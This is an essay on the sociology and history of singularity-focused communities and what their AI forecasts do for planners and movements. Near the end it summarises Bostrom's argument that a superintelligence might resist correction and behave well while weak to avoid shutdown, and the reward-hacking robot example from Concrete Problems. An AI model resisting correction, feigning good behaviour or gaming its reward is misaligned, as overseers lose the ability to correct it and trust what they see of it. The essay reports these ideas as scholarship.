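# The sociology of singularity-focused communities and the function of their forecasts

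## The singularity idea and the communities built around it

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which technological change, usually because of artificial intelligence (AI), becomes too fast and too deep for people to predict or control. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s. Since about 1990, groups have formed around the expectation that such a change is coming soon, first on mailing lists and later through a research institute, conferences, online forums and charities. Some members look forward to the change, others dread it, and many would never use the word "singularity" for it.

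Members and outsiders have long argued over how these communities relate to mainstream machine learning research (work published at the field's main conferences or done in university and company laboratories), who funds and joins them, and what their forecasts are for. The last question is the hardest to settle. A forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive, which members call a timeline, works as a planning tool if its content changes what people decide. It works as a movement narrative if it helps recruit, motivate and unite people, whether or not anyone acts on the details. A forecast can do both, and neither role depends on it coming true. A group may stay united for decades around a wrong date, and accuracy doesn't guarantee that anyone will change their plans.

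### One word, three meanings

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through an obituary. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. His account does not mention machine intelligence. Ulam also did not attribute the words to von Neumann, his friend and fellow mathematician. He wrote only that "one conversation centered on" the subject, and later writers turned his summary into a quotation.

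By 2007, people were using the word "singularity" for at least three different theories. Yudkowsky (2007), a theorist who had founded a small AI research institute, identified them as accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion, and split each into a modest core claim and a strong one.

The American inventor Kurzweil (2001) gave the fullest statement of accelerating change in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He argued that evolutionary processes, among which he counted technology, use the methods of one stage to create the next, so their pace grows exponentially. When a technology succeeds, people put more money and effort into it, which raises the growth rate itself. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limit, but a new method then replaces it and overall growth continues. His main evidence was a plot of 49 calculators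 and computers from the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

He then extended the argument from computing to technology as a whole, whose rate of progress he took to be doubling every decade. On that assumption, the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 pace. The figure comes from crediting each decade with the pace it reaches at its end: 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. (A smooth doubling gives about 14,800.) The weak point is the extension from computing to all technology, which rests on judgement because progress in general has no agreed unit, while speed per dollar can be measured.

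Theodore Modis, whose work on complexity supplied much of Kurzweil's data, refused to take this step. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a history of these arguments, describes a long quarrel between the two. Modis thinks that growth under competition follows an S-curve, steep in the middle and flat at the end, and that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle for the whole curve. Kurzweil replies that they differ only over when the flattening starts. Modis's method has problems too. He once fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72% of people, but in the United States it now stands at about 92%.

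The event horizon version of the singularity idea comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. In a January 1983 magazine column, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces in part, he expected people to create intelligences greater than their own, and history then to pass through a transition as opaque as the centre of a black hole. He was complaining partly as a novelist, since nobody could write a realistic story set after this transition. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong version of the idea with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played as well as it did.

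Ten years later, Vinge (1993) predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk at a NASA symposium, that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. After being told that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, he specified that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought that laws could not block them all, because each advance would offer a competitive advantage that someone would be tempted to take. He also described how he could be wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most scientists believed, the hardware of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Progress in chips would then stall in the early 2000s,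 and the singularity would never happen.

The intelligence explosion is the oldest fully worked-out version of the singularity idea. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first within the twentieth century. His paper expressed both the hope and the fear that later divided whole organisations. In a passage that Vinge quotes, he called the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it "is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". But he also held that human survival depends on building it early, a line quoted in organism.earth's *All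 quotes from Irving John Good*.

Yudkowsky compared runaway AI improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. It requires each improvement to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If that average, *k*, is 0.9, a single improvement leads to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or ten in all, counting the first, and the process dies out. If *k* stays above 1, growth continues until it reaches a physical limit. Much of the argument over the intelligence explosion is about *k*, that is, whether smarter systems find improvements faster than improvements get harder to find. Fisher and Severini cite some evidence from economists against a runaway, a 2020 estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. However, that estimate describes human researchers, and the dispute is over what happens when machines take over the research. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence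 Explosion* splits the feedback loop into AI improving AI software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, since training a new model takes less time than building a factory.

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims of the three schools support one another but that their strong claims conflict. Anyone who extends the historical trend in chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes both that people can foresee what such minds will do and that those minds will work no faster than the engineers before them. Kurzweil rejected the idea that people can say nothing about life after the singularity, and he insisted that growth rates would stay finite, however steep the curve looked beforehand.

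These versions of the singularity idea differ in what they allow people to forecast. Proponents of accelerating change can project dates from trends. The intelligence explosion supplies a mechanism but leaves the date open, and the event horizon, taken strictly, rules out any description of what comes next. Vinge's own window of 2005 to 2030 came largely from hardware trends, an approach he borrowed from the accelerating-change school. A group can also organise around the transition without committing itself to a year. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, for example, told its readers that it did not know exactly when the explosion would occur, and that AI looked to it like a software problem that needed new insight and would not be solved by faster chips.

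### From the Extropians to the accelerationists

The first group to take up the idea was the Extropians, a circle around the philosopher Max More. In a glossary of the movement, More (2001) dated the word "Extropian" to 1988 and applied it to people who seek to overcome human limits, live indefinitely and become more intelligent. They were transhumanists, meaning they wanted to use science and technology to carry human evolution past its present form. The Observer (1995) described a mixture of free-market economics, science fiction and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), along with T-shirts, a special handshake and the greeting "Upward and Outward!" The singularity was one of dozens of entries in More's glossary, which also covered digital cash, memes, nanotechnology and the defeat of death.

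An Extropian who went by the name Mark Plus coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believes in the concept of a singularity. Yudkowsky turned it into a movement. By 1996 he was already trying to separate the idea from the Extropians. He wrote that fellow promoters should avoid the word "Extropian" where they could, because "we are packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon". A pseudonymous correspondent, Twirlip of Greymist (1996), quoted the remark in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*. Yudkowsky later asked Plus for ownership of "Singularitarian", according to the entry on the term at the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. Plus agreed, and Yudkowsky redefined the word to require working for a good singularity as well as believing in one.

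He set out what that meant in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) and openly explained why the movement needed such a text. It would add "cohesiveness to the community", make the ideas easier to present to strangers, strengthen commitments and, to some extent, shape the members. This shows an organiser thinking about what holds a movement together, but the text is a statement of principles, not a dated forecast, so it cannot show that timelines served the same purpose.

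In the same year Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to bring about advanced AI sooner. Within months he began to doubt that a highly intelligent machine would automatically be kind, and the institute turned to the question of how to build AI that stays friendly to people. From 2006 to 2012 it ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which began at Stanford University with the help of Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. The speakers included sceptics such as Douglas Hofstadter, Steven Pinker and the science journalist John Horgan, who thought the whole vision religious. Established AI researchers such as Peter Norvig and Rodney Brooks also spoke, as did two founders of the company DeepMind. In December 2012 the institute sold its name and the Summit to Singularity University, a more optimistic training organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded.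 A month later the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

By then much of the activity had moved online. LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking, became the centre of the rationalist community, a network of people concerned with reasoning well and with the dangers of AI. Its membership overlapped with that of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with the resources available. As some effective altruists came to see AI as a possible cause of human extinction, their movement became a large source of money and recruits for AI safety, the field devoted to preventing severe harm from advanced AI. After a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, AI safety also drew in more academics and company researchers who had not been influenced by the Extropians.

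The accelerationists want the transition to come sooner. Some of them call their view "effective accelerationism" to mock effective altruism. Their most prominent voice is the investor Marc Andreessen, who in 2023 dismissed people who warn of catastrophe as "naive ideologues" or opportunists who hope regulation will shield their companies from competitors. Fisher and Severini quote this charge as one of several explanations that attribute the dispute over AI risk to something other than technical disagreement.

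### Common ground and divisions

Nearly everyone in this sequence thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, is possible and probably near. Most expect superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at almost everything, to follow. They also agree that the result would be a break in history, but they disagree about what to do. Kurzweil and the accelerationists welcome the transition. MIRI, which Yudkowsky created to hasten it, now wants an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Much of the AI safety field expects the technology to arrive anyway and tries to steer it, often from inside the companies building it.

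A less prominent disagreement is about how much people's choices can affect the singularity. Kurzweil has called it humanity's destiny. The Singularity Institute disagreed, arguing that nobody would bother to intervene in a predetermined outcome. Vinge thought people could not prevent the singularity but might still set its starting conditions. People have reason to use a timeline for planning only if they believe their choices can make some difference.

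### Whom to count

Many of these people reject the label. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought AI risk to a wide readership, the philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on surveys of experts rather than the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has also distanced himself from the movement. Fisher and Severini think such people still hold the old assumptions but express them in new vocabulary, and call them all "transformationalists", whatever they call themselves. Their case is persuasive for Suleyman, who treats exponential growth as close to a law of technology, but weaker for Bostrom, since two people can reach the same expectation for different reasons.

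Their criticism of Bostrom's surveys is harder to dismiss. In the more recent polling, only 31% of those invited replied, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. Bostrom and his co-author, Vincent Müller, acknowledged that people who think AGI is a silly topic seldom answer questionnaires about it. The results may therefore partly reflect the opinion of a singularity-focused community rather than that of the AI field as a whole.

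This boundary problem affects every study of these groups. A researcher who counts only self-described Singularitarians will find a small movement that had largely given up its name by 2013, with a few donors and little presence in the laboratories. Adding LessWrong, effective altruism and the AI safety organisations brings in large philanthropic grants and many working scientists. A researcher who counts everyone who expects a transition soon must also include the heads of the leading AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October 2026 that it had begun that year. This definition itself removes the gap between the communities and mainstream research. It also means that investors' money far exceeds the donations and that a forecast may be a company's business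 plan.

Individuals can also be hard to classify. Geoffrey Hinton spent his career at the centre of mainstream neural network research and left Google in 2023 over his fears about AI. His case is evidence that the communities reach the top of the field if he counts as a member, and otherwise that researchers can arrive at the same fears from within the field. Who gets counted also depends on the records used, which were not designed to define membership. A database of conference papers misses people who publish only on forums, and a forum's survey misses laboratory employees who share its users' expectations but never post there.

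## Theories of what forecasts do for planners and for movements

Members of singularity-focused communities, however these are defined, make forecasts and argue about them. Sociologists have several theories of what a forecast does before anyone can check it. They developed most of these theories by studying banks, microchips, crops and protest movements, so the theories fit AI imperfectly.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

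The sociology of expectations studies how claims about future technology shape current funding, careers and policy. Its central claim, from Van Lente's *Promising technology* (1993), is that people convert promises into requirements. *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes how this happens. Someone describes vaguely what a technology might do. Interested funders and engineers then specify the functions it would need, and these become goals. The goals justify a protected space, usually a budget and a research project. The cycle then repeats, and each round may or may not narrow the gap between promise and performance.

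*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006, quoted in Nerlich, 2017) called expectations "constitutive" or "performative", meaning that they help to create what they describe, beginning with the interest of people whose support a technology needs. A promise can attract investment, talent and legitimacy (Barkett, 2026, *The Compulsory Imaginary*), which all make the promise easier to keep.

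In *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, Joly describes a later stage of the process, when the requirement looks like a necessity. By then the alternatives have often disappeared because nobody funded them early on. In agriculture, for example, molecular biologists presented conventional plant breeding as an old technology with little room for improvement, and research institutions committed so heavily to genetically modified crops that ecological methods lost their chance to develop.

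Joly thinks a promise needs a widely recognised problem, a credible promiser and a reason to hurry. The reason is often a race, as when European officials warn that the continent must innovate quickly or lose its way of life. A timeline can also give a reason to hurry. A funder can put off thinking about a machine that might arrive some day, but a machine forecast within ten years becomes a matter for the current budget.

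Most of this research concerns hopeful promises. Borup and Konrad observed that positive expectations outweigh negative ones in most fields of science and technology. AI safety is unusual in that the expectation of disaster attracts the money and creates the jobs, but the same mechanism applies. Borup and Konrad note that expectations contain a script, a set of roles for people to play in the future they describe, and a forecast of dangerous AI includes an obvious role for someone who can make it safe. Joly adds that large promises provoke large counter-claims. Advocates of nanotechnology promised to feed the hungry and cure the blind, and were soon debating "grey goo", a scenario of runaway tiny machines that had little to do with the research.

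Promises can also survive failure. Borup and Konrad describe cycles in which expectations collapse and later return, sometimes with almost the same content. Pesch (2019), in *Democracy versus innovation*, points out that promisers tend to escape scrutiny by blaming a failure on too little money, too much legislation or an unready society. Joly similarly complains that nobody has to answer for a failed promise if disappointment is treated as a natural phase, as it is in the "hype cycle", a chart by the consultancy Gartner on which every new technology passes through a trough of disillusionment.

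None of this implies that a promise is false. People who are right about a technology also have to raise money and recruit allies before they can prove it, and they use the same methods.

### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

The sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948 with the example of a bank. Depositors hear a rumour that the bank is about to fail and rush to withdraw their savings. The bank cannot pay everyone at once, so it fails, even if its finances were sound when the rumour began. In a self-defeating prophecy, people believe a warning and act on it, so the predicted event doesn't happen.

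Both effects could apply to AI. Investors who believe that AGI is near may pay for the chips and researchers that bring it nearer. Governments that believe the same forecast and fear AGI may restrict the research and delay it. The comparison with the bank is limited, however, because a bank's survival depends almost entirely on what depositors believe, whereas belief can speed up a technology only if that technology is possible. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had, more money may only fund a longer search.

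Self-defeating forecasts are also hard to score. Suppose someone warns of a catastrophe, a government responds, and no catastrophe occurs. Supporters will credit the warning, and sceptics will say there was never any danger. To choose between these explanations, an observer needs evidence of who acted differently because of the warning and what would probably have happened if they hadn't.

### Moore's law as a forecast and a target

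Performativity is the power of a description or forecast to help bring about, or prevent, what it describes. The standard technological example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, used a graph with five data points to predict that the number of components on the most economical chip would double every year for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975. Mollick (2006) explains that Moore's argument was about cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon over more of them, but beyond some point defects ruin too many chips. The number of components that gave the lowest cost per component was rising every year.

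Moore's law gradually turned from a forecast into a target. A chip company cannot shrink its transistors alone, because it depends on suppliers of materials and equipment who must begin their own work years ahead. If they all plan for the same rate of doubling, each can invest with some confidence that the others will be ready. Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that Moore used the law deliberately to push Intel's engineers, sell its chips and beat its rivals. Moore and his closest associates promoted it across the industry and set up national and then international roadmaps, which were shared schedules for the technology that chipmakers would need. The consortium SEMATECH had already drawn up the first semiconductor roadmaps in 1987, according to the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004). Moore said that the law "almost drove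 the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress" (quoted in Bits&Chips, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*).

Some observers doubt that the forecast had so much effect. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian David Brock compares the law to an act of Congress, which the leading firms agreed to uphold because it helped them coordinate. Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired*, instead thinks the trend lies in the materials themselves, so that people could do little to speed it up and perhaps not much to slow it down. These views are hard to test against each other without a second chip industry that developed without the forecast. Lécuyer's history does show that firms organised their work around the forecast, which is enough to make it a planning tool. It is harder to determine how much faster chips improved as a result.

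Mollick also found that Moore's law looks accurate partly because people kept rewording it. In 1975 Moore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by 1980. Over ten years, annual doubling multiplies the number of components by 1,024, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32. Moore expected a new kind of memory chip to use up the remaining gains from clever design before the slowdown. That chip failed because natural background radiation disturbed it, and the slowdown came almost at once. Moore was right about the new rate but overestimated the number of components. By the early 1980s engineers were treating the law as a rule about memory chips, and journalists later turned it into a claim that performance doubles every 18 months. A forecast can therefore seem to fulfil itself because people keep changing what it means. The same could happen with AGI forecasts,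 since forecasters define AGI differently.

Moore's law had advantages that a singularity timeline lacks. Engineers could count components, they got a new result every year or two, and the people who believed the forecast ran the factories. An intelligence explosion would happen once, if at all, and most people who follow AI timelines don't run laboratories. The heads of AI companies do, so the comparison fits them better than forum readers.

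### How movements use a forecast

Firms need schedules, but a movement must first persuade people that they share a problem. The sociologists Robert Benford and David Snow call this work framing and divide it into three tasks. Diagnostic framing identifies a problem and who or what is to blame for it. Prognostic framing proposes a remedy. Motivational framing gives people a reason to act now, and to do it themselves.

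A timeline contributes most to the third task. Someone who fears superintelligence and thinks it will probably arrive within ten years can diagnose a reckless race between companies, propose an international halt and point to the date as the reason to join this year. An accelerationist with the same forecast can diagnose needless death from diseases that AI could cure, propose faster construction and use the date to attract engineers. The forecast doesn't determine the diagnosis or the remedy, which helps to explain how people who agree about timelines can end up in opposing camps.

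Urgency can also backfire, because recruits may conclude that nothing they do will matter if the date is too close. A movement organiser therefore has reason to prefer a date near enough to alarm people but far enough away to leave them time to help. This incentive doesn't show that any particular forecaster has given in to it, since a sincere forecaster might publish the same date.

Vagueness can also be useful to a movement. For *Implications of Transhumanist Future Visions on Present-Day Social and Technological Innovation*, Jeffrey (2025) interviewed transhumanists and concluded that their movement's flexibility lets very different people mobilise together but also causes it to fragment. A precise forecast would give such a coalition more to disagree about.

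### A social break before the technical one

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, combines several of these mechanisms. Jedlička criticises scenarios of "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence as AI systems take over economic, cultural and political roles. Jedlička objects that the public in these scenarios hardly reacts, although earlier technological upheavals provoked organised resistance, such as the Luddites' machine-breaking in 1811 and 1812.

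He therefore separates the technological singularity from what he calls the "social singularity", a break in society caused by the expectation that the technological one is near. People who hear this forecast interpret it according to their own interests, and some organise to hasten the technological singularity while others organise to stop it. If they become strong enough to change how institutions develop, deploy or govern AI, the social singularity has occurred, whether or not the technological one ever does. Ordinary protest or regulatory delay doesn't count. The reaction might prevent the technological singularity, which would make the original forecast self-defeating, or it might fail, in which case the pessimists, like Cassandra, will have been right but ignored.

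Jedlička cites early signs of mobilisation, including hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data and American screenwriters' 2023 demand for protective rules on AI. He accepts, however, that current protests are too small to halt the technology.

One weakness of the concept as a research tool is that Jedlička gives no measure of when a reaction is strong enough to qualify. He also thinks the timing of such upheavals is very hard to predict, and his definition seems to cover both a building boom and a ban, since either could redirect AI development. The concept is still useful because it shows that a forecast can have large consequences before its date arrives, and those consequences are not evidence that the forecast was right.

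### When the date passes

For decades, the usual model of a failed prediction came from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their paid observers joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucers. Neither came. According to the book, Martin then received a message that the group's goodness had averted the flood, and followers who had avoided publicity began to seek converts. In the book's explanation, which became known as cognitive dissonance, people who have given up a great deal for a belief find its failure painful, and if they support one another, they ease the discomfort by keeping the belief and persuading others to share it.

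*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) compares the book with newly unsealed research notes in Festinger's papers and finds its central claims false. The group had been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead, a physician and one of Martin's main followers, had written to editors about the coming flood. The book states that apparently none of them published his first letter, but a magazine printed it in September 1954. The book also treats similar events differently. It includes more than an hour spent instructing a cemetery salesman in early December in a period of little recruitment, but cites an hour and a half with an air force sergeant on 18 December as an example of the new zeal.

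The observers also influenced the group they were studying. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night the prediction failed, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, then returned and announced that his doubts were gone. She wrote the message about the averted flood only after that. The group soon dissolved. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and she never defended the prediction in the 24 volumes of her later teachings.

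Kelly argues partly from silence, since he found no record that Laughead or his wife formally recanted. He also accepts that members kept their faith for several days and that Martin and the Laugheads still believed in messages from aliens after giving up the date. Singularity-focused communities could also give up a forecast date and keep their worldview.

Other cases give little support to the idea that failure increases zeal. Kelly cites studies of a Pentecostal group that did not start recruiting after its predicted apocalypse failed to arrive, a Baha'i group that lost members and conviction, and the Jehovah's Witnesses, whose recruitment suffered. Melton's *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* set out the older view that such tests tend to strengthen religious groups. Kelly replies that scholars mostly study the groups that survived. He says that of Melton's five examples, two fell apart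 at once, one lost many members and one has an unknown fate. The Jehovah's Witnesses show that a movement can outlive several failed dates, but other movements may not survive or grow more fervent.

Kelly's findings also affect the rationalist community's account of itself. In the LessWrong discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a commenter noted that Yudkowsky's essay "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs" relied on Festinger's book. The commenter also joked that, if Kelly is right, the psychologists responded to the failure of their own prediction by winning converts to it.

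AI timelines seldom fail as clearly as Martin's prediction did. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of AGI within five years is not proved wrong if AGI does not arrive by then. Only a longer record can show whether such forecasts are any good, and forecasters can revise them well before any deadline.

### A planning example

Suppose an organisation can fund only one of two projects. Project A, an emergency measure, yields 10 units of benefit if the transition to advanced AI comes within five years and 2 if it comes later. Project B trains students, who will need more than five years to become useful, so it yields 0 if the transition comes within five years and 8 if it comes later.

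If *p* is the probability of a transition within five years, A has an expected value of 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 8*p*. B has an expected value of 8(1 − *p*), or 8 − 8*p*. A is better only when *p* is above 37.5%.

| Probability within five years | Value of A | Value of B | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 | 7.2 | B |
| 30% | 4.4 | 5.6 | B |
| 45% | 5.6 | 4.4 | A |

The organisation still chooses B when its forecast probability rises from 10% to 30%, but switches after the smaller rise from 30% to 45%. An outsider who saw it stick with B after the first revision might wrongly conclude that it had ignored its own forecast.

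If the organisation can also choose project C, which yields 7 whenever the transition comes, C is the best choice at any probability between 12.5% and 62.5%. The organisation would now switch from B to C when the forecast rose from 10% to 30%, a revision that made no difference before. It would then stay with C at 45%, although the rise from 30% to 45% previously changed its choice. An unchanged plan may therefore mean that the forecast plays no part in planning, that it has not crossed a threshold, or that the plan suits a wide range of dates. One way to find out is to ask the planners in advance what probability would change their minds.

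Organisations usually change their plans gradually. If each extra unit of money does less good than the last, an organisation will divide its budget between projects and adjust the shares as its forecast changes. An observer can also wrongly credit the forecast for a changed plan, because a manager may have wanted the new plan all along and cited the forecast afterwards.

### Four tests for a forecast

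These theories suggest four questions to ask about any AI timeline. The most basic is whether it makes a claim that can be checked later, which requires an event, a date or probability, and a way to decide whether the event happened. "AGI is coming soon" does not meet this standard. The history of Moore's law shows why the wording must also stay fixed. Planners need this precision to know what they are preparing for, but a movement can often do without it.

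Forecasters who follow the evidence should, over a long period, move their dates both closer and further away, because they cannot know beforehand which way the next piece of news will point. A run of revisions in one direction proves little, since real progress can beat expectations several times in a row. A date that always stays ten years away is more suspicious, as is a forecaster who treats every piece of news as a reason for greater urgency.

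It also matters whether a decision depends on the forecast. As in the planning example, the evidence is a choice that people would make differently if the forecast probability were different, preferably one that somebody identified before the forecast changed. Statements of concern don't count, nor do decisions that the same people would have made whatever date was forecast.

Finally, one can compare how planners and movements respond when a forecast fails. A planner should record the error, find its cause and reconsider whatever depended on the forecast. Members of a movement may redefine the event, blame outsiders, quietly drop the date or leave. A burst of recruitment is also possible, but after Kelly's work an observer has to check for it rather than assume it.

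A forecast can pass all four tests and still hold a movement together. Engineers set schedules by Moore's law, while Intel used it to sell chips and rally its suppliers. Likewise, a laboratory might use a forecast of AGI by 2030 to choose which project to fund this year, and the same forecast might be why its volunteers turn up at the weekend.

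## Historical records: how singularity advocates and AI researchers came to work together

AI researchers spoke at the Singularity Summit, the movement's main conference, from its first year. Sebastian Thrun, whose Stanford team had won a race for driverless cars the year before, spoke at the 2006 summit alongside Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Later speakers included Intel's chief technology officer, Justin Rattner, and David Ferrucci, who led the team behind IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson. Of the 2012 speakers, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell became a prominent critic of AI forecasts, while Christopher Olah co-founded Anthropic. Speaking at the summit didn't mean a researcher agreed with the movement, and there is better evidence of the field's opinion at the time.

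### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the AI researchers' association AAAI, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Thrun, Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, but nobody from the Singularity Institute. The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman, reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", and about a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and shifting attention to nearer problems.

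The panelists had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, so they knew the argument they were rejecting. However, the chairs gave no probability and hardly any reasoning for the "low likelihood" they wanted to publicise. They did report that AI scientists openly called their progress somewhat disappointing. Singularity advocates were influencing what AI researchers discussed well before they changed their views. Some panelists thought that non-experts had created a sense of urgency around the study, and the chairs mentioned Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of it.

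The panel still took some concerns seriously. Its members wanted more research on verifying how complex systems behave, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could study how likely one was. Another subgroup warned that criminals or hostile governments might one day build malware that learns. Horvitz and Selman (2012) republished the findings as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* in a book of academic essays on the singularity. A reply in the same book predicted that nobody would need to "cry in the wilderness", because more and more people would join the endeavour, mostly for happy reasons.

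Bart Selman later described the change in mood in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of undated slides published by the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. He recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside AI too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, "a good fraction" of AI researchers thought progress was speeding up dramatically. His main explanation was that machines had begun to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades on planning and reasoning methods that assumed perception would come from elsewhere, and it was now available.

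Selman also admitted that the field had not expected this advance. The core ideas of neural networks dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data, and by the time these were available many researchers had moved on to other methods. He took this as evidence for the "hardware hypothesis" of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had long argued that progress in AI depended mainly on faster computers. Kurzweil had built his forecasts on a similar premise, so the advance made one of the singularity advocates' own arguments look stronger. In his slides, Selman also recommended "Friendly AI by design", which he credited to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, although "Friendly AI" was originally Yudkowsky's term.

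### DeepMind's first investor

DeepMind's founders already took the singularity advocates' ideas seriously. One of them, Shane Legg, had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch had given him a prize for his work. But the founders lacked money, and in 2010 few investors would listen to a pitch for AGI.

Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder, spoke at the Singularity Summit that August. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, the talk was a pretext for getting a minute with Peter Thiel, who funded the event, and Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited. Thiel had told the previous year's Summit that his greatest fear was that the singularity would take too long, not that robots would rise up. He contributed £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised, and he and other early investors made a 5,000% return when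 Google bought the company in 2014.

Hassabis later gave his own version, which Business Insider repeats from The New York Times. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so at a party at Thiel's house he talked about how the bishop and the knight have the same value but different strengths. Thiel invited the founders back the next day and eventually invested about $2.25 million, which matches Hodson's figure at the exchange rate of the time, roughly $1.60 to the pound. The two versions also agree that Hassabis prepared for a year. However, Hodson relied mostly on anonymous sources, and Hassabis told the chess story after the pitch had succeeded. It is hard to know how much the chess conversation influenced Thiel, who already wanted AGI.

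Later accounts can also give the community too much credit. In the forum exchange *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn, who made his money from Skype and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, corrected the title's claim. He said he had missed the first funding round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company.

Researchers also sometimes warned outsiders. Elon Musk met Hassabis at a conference in 2012 and explained that he was building rockets partly to preserve human consciousness if civilisation collapsed. *The control key* (2023) describes how Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats.

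### From *Superintelligence* to *Concrete Problems*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) presented this worry as an academic argument. Bostrom argued that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable machine could pursue almost any goal. Most goals are easier to achieve if the machine has more resources and isn't switched off, so a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal would have reason to gather resources and resist correction, even though nobody had made it to seek power. It might also behave well while it was weak, to avoid being switched off. Little of this was new to readers of Yudkowsky, but it now came from an Oxford professor and a university press. Within weeks, Musk recommended the book on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

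In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought academics, company researchers and singularity advocates together in Puerto Rico. The organisers kept journalists out, so most of what outsiders know comes from participants and from the open letter that followed. Thousands of people signed the letter, including Horvitz, Selman, the founders of DeepMind and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. LeCun later ridiculed predictions of extinction.

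The letter's wording helps explain how so many people could sign it. It called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction or forecast any dates. Its longer companion document did discuss the intelligence explosion, and quoted the AAAI panel at length, including its scepticism and its call for more research. The scepticism had been the panel's main finding in 2009, with the call for research as a qualification, but the 2015 document used the same passage to justify a research programme, which Musk funded with $10 million.

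*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, restated concerns about AI safety as machine learning problems. It defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and its running example was a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it that vases matter (a negative side effect). If it earned a reward whenever it saw no mess, it might close its eyes (reward hacking). Its owner couldn't check every room, so it would have to learn from limited feedback. It shouldn't experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, and it should notice when a factory floor differed from the offices where it had trained.

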